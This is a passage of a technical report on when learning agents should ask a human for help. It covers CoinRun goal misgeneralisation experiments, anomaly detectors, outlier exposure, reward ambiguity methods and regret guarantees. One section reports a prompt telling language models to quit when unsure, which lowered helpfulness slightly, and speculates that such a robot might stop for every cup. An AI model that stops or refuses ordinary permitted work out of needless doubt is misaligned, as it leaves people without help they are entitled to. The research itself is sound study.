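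Developers can't always supply levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a training method that relies on such levels, and notes that developers may need a different approach if none are available before deployment. Predicting which goal an agent will learn is also hard. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem with agents from over 100 training pipelines, in over 250 unfamiliar environments each. An agent that asked for help could avoid pursuing the wrong goal even if nobody had predicted it.

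### Questions that came after the coin

In 2024, Tu Trinh and colleagues, including Plaut, tested whether an agent playing the video game CoinRun would ask for help. The agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the right end, but in the test levels the coin was elsewhere. At each time step, the agent could ask for help from a supervisor, a second agent trained on levels like the test ones. The supervisor then chose the action for that step, and the first agent resumed control at the next step unless it asked again. The researchers ran the test on 1,000 random seeds, the numbers the game uses to generate its levels.

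Five of the triggers used the probabilities that the agent gave to its possible actions. The others used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector with a neural network of its own. Training on familiar inputs teaches this network to map them all close to a single point c, and the familiarity score is

s(x) = −‖h(x) − c‖²

where h(x) is the detector network's output. One version of the detector received the raw game images, and another received the agent's features.

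Asking for help consistently improved the agent's results, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin. Asking at random time steps worked better than the triggers based on action probabilities and about as well as the anomaly detectors.

The agent probably asked for help at the wall because it had never had to choose what to do there without a coin. In training, the coin was always at the wall, and reaching it ended the level. Without the coin, the agent could easily become uncertain. In the middle of a level, it could keep running right, as it had in training.

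An agent in CoinRun can still benefit from asking for help late, because the coin stays where it was and is worth just as much later. But a coffee robot that asked only after sweeping its arm across the counter would already have broken a vase.

### Whether the features contain the coin

To find out why the agent didn't ask for help earlier, Trinh and colleagues trained triggers directly on the test levels. Like the oracles described above, these triggers had an advantage that a deployed agent would lack. The table shows how often the agent asked for help with these triggers.

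| Input to the trigger | Coin visible | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

When the trigger used raw images, it learned to make the agent ask for help only when the coin was on the screen. When it used the agent's features, the agent asked about half as often with the coin visible as with it absent. If the coin were visible half the time, only 31% of those requests would come with the coin on the screen.

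The researchers infer that the agent's features do not represent the coin. If so, the identical-representation argument implies that no trigger using only those features could detect the coin.

The test supports a weaker conclusion. If the features contained nothing related to the coin's presence, the trigger should have fired equally often in both cases. But the features may well represent something else that varies with the coin's presence, such as the wall, which the agent often reaches after leaving the coin behind. They might also contain a faint trace of the coin that training didn't use because the other signal was easier. A more direct test would train a classifier to tell from the features alone whether the coin is visible.

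One of Langosco and colleagues' results also suggests that an agent's features don't always lose all information about the coin. They estimated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, which it could only run into by accident. Their own agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than that, even when it had always been at the right end in training. Trinh and colleagues studied a different agent, though, and its features may still have lost that information.

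### Handing over the rest of the level

Plaut summarises a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026) in which the supervisor, now called a mentor, keeps control until the level ends. Plaut prefers this for high-stakes uses, where the mentor should take over whenever there is substantial uncertainty.

The random baseline also changed. In 2024, it meant asking for help at random time steps. Now, a single random draw at the start of each level determines whether the mentor plays the whole level, which happens with probability p. Asking with probability q at every time step became a separate method, called Heuristic.

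The baseline's average reward is

(1 − p) · R_agent + p · R_mentor

where R_agent and R_mentor are the average rewards of the agent alone and the mentor alone. To beat it, a trigger has to pick out the levels in which the agent would do badly. For example, if the agent alone collected 80% of the coins and the mentor collected all of them, the baseline would have to hand over every level to collect every coin. A perfect trigger would hand over only a fifth of them.

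Neither Deep SVDD nor an ensemble beat the baseline. The best methods were Heuristic and MaxProb. MaxProb is the trigger mentioned earlier that responds to a low top probability.

Heuristic does well without looking at the screen. Its chance of having asked by time step t is 1 − (1 − q)^t, so with q = 1% it is 39% by step 50 and 99% by step 500. An agent that happens to run into the coin often finishes before asking, while one stuck at the wall almost certainly asks eventually. Plaut calls the method a sensible rule of thumb: an agent that has worked on a task for a while without solving it should probably get help.

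Action probabilities did worse than random asking in 2024 but were among the best signals in 2026. The studies may disagree less than this suggests, because asking at random time steps did well in both, and the new baseline, which can't respond to anything that happens during a level, is probably easier to beat. The longer handover may also have helped MaxProb. Under the old rules, an agent that asked at the wall got one step of help and might then turn back towards the wall, whereas under the new rules asking once there can be enough to get the coin.

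The agent also had little room to improve. Average rewards in Plaut's graph of the results range from about 8.2 to 9.6, and a coin is worth 10. The agent must therefore have collected the coin in roughly four levels out of five without help, presumably often because it lay on the route.

Plaut cautions that Heuristic works only because going to the wall is harmless, and suggests changing the game so that the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal. If the agent reached the wall at step 50 with q = 1%, it would have asked for help before then in only 39% of levels. With q = 5%, this would rise to 92%, but the mentor would also take over many levels that the agent could have finished alone. MaxProb would do no better if it still asked mostly at the wall.

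### From a small coin to other tasks

Plaut suspects that the established detectors failed because moving a small yellow coin to a new place is a subtler change than those they usually have to detect. A vase is larger than the coin and is a new object, so it may be easier to detect.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. They mostly made other kinds of changes, and in CoinRun, for instance, they changed the levels' difficulty instead of the coin's position. In each environment, an expert could take over and later hand control back, and every step under the expert's control reduced the score.

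A designer has to choose the threshold before seeing the new environment. Danesh and colleagues chose it by simulating requests for help on the training levels. They trained a deliberately weak agent, let it ask the real agent for help, and kept the threshold that scored best. Choosing the threshold with access to the real test conditions instead made little difference in most environments, so badly chosen thresholds were not the main problem.

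No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, with a probability chosen by the same kind of rehearsal, was among the strongest methods. Scores based on the agent's outputs did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments.

The researchers also trained triggers in the test environments, much as Trinh and colleagues had done. In 15 of the 19 environments, triggers that received raw observations did better than those that received only the agent's features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues conclude that an agent trained only to do its task does not acquire useful information about its own uncertainty in a form that is easy to extract. These results are better evidence than the CoinRun test alone, because they don't depend on a few yellow pixels. But raw observations helped less where they were complex and the agent's features were rich,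 conditions closer to those of a large pretrained model.

These agents are all policies, and a reward model might keep more information than a policy does. In CoinRun's training levels, an agent could succeed by running right whether or not it saw a coin. A reward model has to predict how good a situation is, and representing whatever people are judging is more useful for that task. But if the coin and the right-hand end of the level always occurred together in its training comparisons, those comparisons would be as ambiguous as the agent's training levels.

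Langosco and colleagues' agents offer some indirect evidence. Each had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward and so is more like a reward model. In CoinRun, the actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to value a particular location. The critic therefore learned a substitute for the coin even though it was trained to predict reward. But both parts learned from the game's own reward, not from human comparisons, so the result may not carry over to a model trained on human judgements.

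### Faults that detectors for agents can find

*OOD-RL-Bench* compares detectors on a different kind of change. It uses LunarLander, a game in which an agent has to land a small spacecraft. The agent receives eight numbers rather than an image, including the craft's position, speed and tilt. A change begins a third of the way through each 500-step run, and the benchmark compares each detector's scores with its scores at the same steps of a normal run.

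The table shows which of eight detectors had the highest AUROC for each change. False alarms are the share of normal steps flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of changed steps. The delay is the average number of steps before the first alarm at the detector's preset threshold, and 334 is the maximum.

| Change | AUROC | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 99.9% | 0% | 0.1 |
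| Sensor readings drop to zero | 99.8% | 0% | 0.9 |
| Some readings shuffled in time | 99.9% | 0% | 0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | 99.7% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Stuck engine control | 91.9% | 51% | 45 |
| Every movement exaggerated | 92.7% | 17% | 297 |
| Movements gradually exaggerated | 86.9% | 49% | 326 |
| Delayed readings | 69.7% | 85% | 323 |
| Movements exaggerated only when the main engine fires | 63.6% | 88% | 334 |

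All nine changes are faults in the sensors, the controls or the physics. None adds an object or moves the goal, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a detector could notice a vase or a misplaced coin.

Delayed readings are the most similar to the moved coin. Each reading is a state that the agent has often been in, and only its timing is wrong, so a detector that checks one state at a time can't detect the problem. Shuffled readings also have familiar values, but they no longer fit together, and a detector that tracked patterns over time detected them almost perfectly. A coin in the middle of a level doesn't disturb the physics of the game, so this kind of detector might miss it.

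A high AUROC also didn't guarantee a timely alarm. The detector with the best average AUROC, 87%, predicts the next state and measures how wrong the prediction was. It took 272 steps on average to raise its first alarm, because its threshold was the highest score it had given any of the normal steps set aside for choosing that threshold. In a deployed agent, that alarm could come as late as a request for help made at the wall.

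Some detectors were partly measuring how much time had passed. One that tracks how quickly similar trajectories drift apart had an AUROC of 90% when the benchmark compared steps after a change with steps before it. It also separated later steps from earlier ones in normal runs, with an AUROC of 81%. When the comparison used the same time steps in changed and normal runs, its AUROC fell to 54%. A detector for CoinRun would need the same check, since a score that merely fell over time could do well there for the same reason as Heuristic.

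## Triggers that do not depend on the reward model's confidence

The argument about missed questions assumes that the trigger depends on the network's outputs or features. An agent can instead ask at random or on a schedule. In CoinRun, this did about as well as most detectors. The agent is then as likely to ask about a vase as about anything else, even if the reward model can't distinguish the vase from a clear counter.

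### Random and scheduled questions

The formula used for random questions in CoinRun also gives the chance that a robot asks a question while a vase is present. Suppose the vase stands on the counter for 20 steps, and the robot's arm reaches it after five. A robot that asks on 1% of steps has an 18% chance of asking while the vase is there and a 5% chance of asking before its arm reaches the vase.

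| Rule | Steps with a question | Chance of asking within 20 steps | Chance of asking within 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1% | 18% | 5% |
| Random | 5% | 64% | 23% |
| Random | 11% | 90% | 44% |
| Every 20th step | 5% | 100% | 25% |

The schedule in the last row always produces a question while the vase is present, but three times out of four the question comes too late. (This assumes that the vase's arrival has nothing to do with the schedule.)

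Random questions work better when mistakes do little harm and situations recur. If a new vase appeared for 20 steps every morning, a robot asking on 1% of steps would break four or five vases, on average, before the first morning with a question. Unlike the answers to a detector's questions, the answers to random questions come from a fair sample of the robot's working day, so the owner can also use them to estimate how often the robot is wrong, including in scenes that no detector would flag.

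### Prediction error as a sign of novelty

Another approach trains a second network to imitate a fixed one on typical inputs. On unusual inputs the imitation should be poor, so its error can serve as a measure of novelty. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applied this to a language reward model. Their predictor reads a prompt and a response and tries to reproduce the numbers in one of the reward model's hidden layers. They then subtract a multiple of the squared error from the reward:

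adjusted reward = r(x) − λ‖P(x) − T(x)‖²

Here T(x) is the reward model's hidden layer, P(x) is the prediction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and the adjusted reward was used for best-of-n selection among them. The predictor was trained only on the language model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table shows the share of problems with a correct selected answer, first at the number of candidates that worked best and then at 512.

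| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder maths) | BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Prediction error alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

With the reward alone, accuracy fell as the number of candidates grew, because a larger pool contains more answers that the reward model overrates. Adding the prediction error prevented most of that loss. On the two unfamiliar sets, the prediction error worked better alone than combined with the reward, which reflects the reward model's weakness there as much as the detector's strength.

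An example in the paper suggests that the error can reflect novelty in an answer's format. The reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The answer broke the required format, which Yu and colleagues give as the likely reason for its high error. A wrong answer in the right format might not have had such a high error.

The predictor imitates the reward model's features, T(x), which may be the same for a clear counter and a counter with a vase. But the identical-representation argument doesn't quite apply, because the predictor takes the input directly. If the vase changes the prediction P(x), the error can rise even when T(x) stays the same. However, the predictor was trained on neither vases nor purple counters, so there is no reason to expect it to react more strongly to a vase than to a purple counter.

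In the paper's comparisons, larger predictors imitated the reward model more closely but were worse at selecting answers, probably because they also imitated it well on unusual responses. Accuracy with 512 candidates reached at most 74.9% when the target was a network with random weights, compared with 81.0% when it was the reward model's features. The random network best avoids the third premise, because preference training could not have taught it to ignore anything, but it was the worse target here, at least on maths problems. The researchers never used the error to trigger a question, so we don't know how many needless questions it would cause.

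### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

Outlier exposure attacks the last premise, that the network may be confident anyway. Developers add a collection of unfamiliar inputs to the training set and teach the network to be uncertain about them:

loss = ℓ(f(x), y) + α ℓ(f(x′), u)

Here ℓ is the usual classification loss, x is a familiar input with label y, x′ is an outlier, u is the uniform distribution over the classes, and α weights the second term. For a reward model, the natural equivalent of u would be 50% confidence in each comparison that involves an outlier. The third premise weakens too, because learning features that distinguish outliers from familiar inputs now reduces the loss.

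Li and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 network trained normally with one trained with outlier exposure. The second was better at detecting most sets of new classes, but no better at detecting handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs it had trained on. Its accuracy also fell on familiar images, and fell by more than 10% on images with covariate shift. A coffee robot with the same problem would ask more often about new objects and make more mistakes in a dim kitchen.

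Developers can instead train the network to assign outliers to an added "unseen" class, as in the earlier experiment with keyboards and porcupines. That network failed to reject hamsters and mice, which Li and colleagues attribute to both being more similar to the known classes than to the training outliers, cups and skyscrapers. They measured similarity from the class names, which is a little risky because "mouse" can also mean the computer device, a close match for "keyboard". But the mice in CIFAR-100 are animals, and they do look more like porcupines than like cups.

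The coffee robot would probably ask about the vase if its outliers were jugs and bowls on ordinary counters, but probably not if they were motorways and forests. A designer who thinks of jugs could also put them in the owner's comparisons, but outliers take less work because nobody has to judge them. The designer only has to decide that such things deserve a question. Li and colleagues doubt that developers can choose representative examples for a task like driving, where the surprises are different each time.

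### Several rewards that fit the same data

The robot could also keep several possible reward functions and ask a question when they favour different actions. The trigger is then ambiguity about the reward instead of novelty. A purple counter wouldn't prompt a question unless some of the possible reward functions depended on colour.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, derive such a set from a reward that a designer has written down. They treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

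P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

The written reward has weights w̃, the intended reward has weights w*, and φ̃ is the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training. A larger β means a more reliable designer. In the paper's example, a robot trains on a map of dirt, grass and targets, then encounters lava. Training included no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero and the intended weight on lava drops out of the formula. The robot's beliefs about that weight therefore stay as broad as they were before it saw the written reward. The weight c on broken vases drops out of the owner's comparisons in the same way.

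The robot then samples possible rewards and picks the route that does best under the worst of them. With sampled values of −10, 0 and +10 for c, the quick route scores 8 less than the careful one in the worst case, so the robot goes round the vase without asking anyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such a robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) takes up the idea of asking the designer questions. It assumes little about the intended reward except that the agent can approximately compute its beliefs about that reward.

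Like the members of an ensemble, these candidate rewards can differ about the vase only if their inputs represent it. In a harder version of the lava test, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements of each square. It still largely avoided lava when the rewards used these measurements, but it did worse when they used the outputs of a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets, which had already classified each lava square as one of those types. The third premise therefore still holds if a designer builds the candidates on features that no longer represent the vase.

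Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, deal with this by changing what the network learns. Their network has several output layers, called heads, that share features. All the heads must fit the labelled data, and training also pushes them towards statistically independent predictions on unlabelled data from the new environment. The method rewards independence rather than just disagreement because a head that always gave the opposite answer would rely on the same features. If the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, one head may learn to recognise the animal and another the background. The researchers then request labels for the images on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow in a desert, and keep the most accurate head.

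The test used photographs in which every waterbird in the training set appeared against water and every landbird against land. The table gives the accuracy for the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy.

| Method, with two members or heads | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, with labels to choose the better member | 36.0% |
| Heads trained to differ, with labels to choose the better one | 82.4% |

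Labels hardly helped the ordinary ensemble, presumably because both of its members had learned the background. This is good evidence that deliberate diversity matters more than the number of models. With as few as four labels, the method also beat two alternatives that used 128.

The coffee robot would need unlabelled pictures of counters with vases before it started work, so someone or something must already have encountered them. Even then, if the new pictures also contained purple counters, two heads could satisfy the training objective by disagreeing about purple while still agreeing about the vase. More heads would make this less likely. Lee and colleagues found that 20 heads covered the range of straight boundaries that fitted a two-dimensional problem, but a kitchen can vary in many more ways.

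The ACE agent applied a similar idea to CoinRun. According to *CoinRun*, it first trained on levels with the coin at the right end, then recorded the first 50 time steps of 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward. It used these recordings to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right end. It could show a person a high-scoring image for each candidate and ask which was correct. After that single answer, it trained on the new levels using the chosen reward.

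| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Trained normally | 59.1% |
| ACE, using the average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.7% |

The agent went back for coins that a normally trained agent ignored, so the improvement wasn't only luck. But it still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and the algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard to check. The third row doesn't show that averaging is cautious. If breaking the vase scored −10 under one candidate and +10 under the other, the average would be zero, and the robot would take the quick route through the vase.

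The timing of ACE's question is more encouraging. It came before the agent acted on either goal, whereas the agents in the earlier experiments mostly asked after passing the coin.

### Instructions to stop when in doubt

A language model can judge from its general knowledge whether an action is risky. Plaut describes a 2025 experiment with Bonagiri and others in which 12 language models carried out 144 simulated tasks with tools such as web browsers. One prompt told them to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Compared with the standard prompt, it raised average safety by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. A prompt that only mentioned the option to quit raised safety by 0.17.

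This trigger depends on what the model learned before anyone collected preferences, so it challenges the third premise. A robot controlled by such a model would probably recognise a broken vase as a possible negative consequence, even if its reward model gave the vase no weight. It might also stop for every cup. The experiment had no comparison prompt that urged safety without offering the option to quit, so part of the improvement may have come from the reminder to be careful. Another language model assigned the scores.

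### Guarantees for an agent that asks

The proof mentioned at the start of this report, that an agent can approach its mentor's performance while asking less and less often, comes from work that uses no reward model at all. In Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the agent never observes a reward, and learns only from seeing what the mentor would do. It asks some questions at random, to learn the mentor's policy. It also asks whenever

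min ‖s_t − s‖ > ε

where s_t is the current state and the minimum runs over certain earlier states s. These are the ones in which this rule prompted a question and the mentor chose the action that the agent now proposes. Before sweeping its arm across the counter, the coffee robot would compare the scene only with counters where the mentor had swept.

In the proof, random questions limit how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's, and questions triggered by the distance rule limit the harm from each such mistake. Multiplying the two limits gives a bound on the total extra chance of catastrophe, and this bound approaches zero as the number of steps T grows.

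The mentor's policy must also be simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues prove that without this condition, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible states into many small sections, so that an answer about one section gives no information about the others. The agent never asks about most sections, so it has to guess in them.

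*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the guarantee to environments in which actions determine later states, so damage such as a broken vase can be permanent. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some earlier guarantees judged an agent only on the situations it had got itself into, so an agent that had done irreparable damage could still count as successful afterwards.

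Both results rely on an assumption called local generalisation:

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖

Here μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in one step, m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, and L is a constant. In words, an action the mentor chose in a similar state must be nearly as safe as the one the mentor would choose now.

Let s be a counter with a vase the owner loves, and s′ a clear counter, which the mentor sweeps. Suppose sweeping s has a 10% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and going around the vase is perfectly safe. The left side is then 0.9, so the distance between the two counters must be at least 0.9/L. The assumption therefore requires a similarity measure that already depends on whether the vase is there. If the two counters are identical in the features the measure uses, the distance is zero, the assumption is false and the guarantee doesn't apply.

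The agent needs to know only the distance to the nearest relevant state, not how the measure works. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an out-of-distribution detector could supply this distance, although the proof needs it to be exact. The theory therefore supports asking for help when a state is unfamiliar, but it doesn't show that any existing detector measures unfamiliarity in the right way.

Using raw pixels would avoid relying on features, since a vase always changes some pixels. The difficulty would then be the large number of dimensions, n. In the 2025 paper, the limit on the number of questions over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the threshold ε is T^(−1/(n+1)). The table applies these formulas to a million steps, ignoring constant factors.

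| Dimensions | Steps with a question, at most | Threshold ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.001 |
| 10 | 53% | 0.28 |
| 100 | 93% | 0.87 |
| 4,096 (a 64 × 64 grey image) | 99.8% | 0.997 |

These are worst-case limits, and real kitchens vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. Plaut and colleagues also expect that starting with existing data would considerably reduce the number of questions. But the threshold is also a problem, because if L is 2, the assumption guarantees only that the two counters are at least 0.45 apart. That distance is enough to trigger a question in ten dimensions, but in a hundred the robot could still sweep the vase off the counter without asking, because the guarantee becomes useful only after far more than a million steps.
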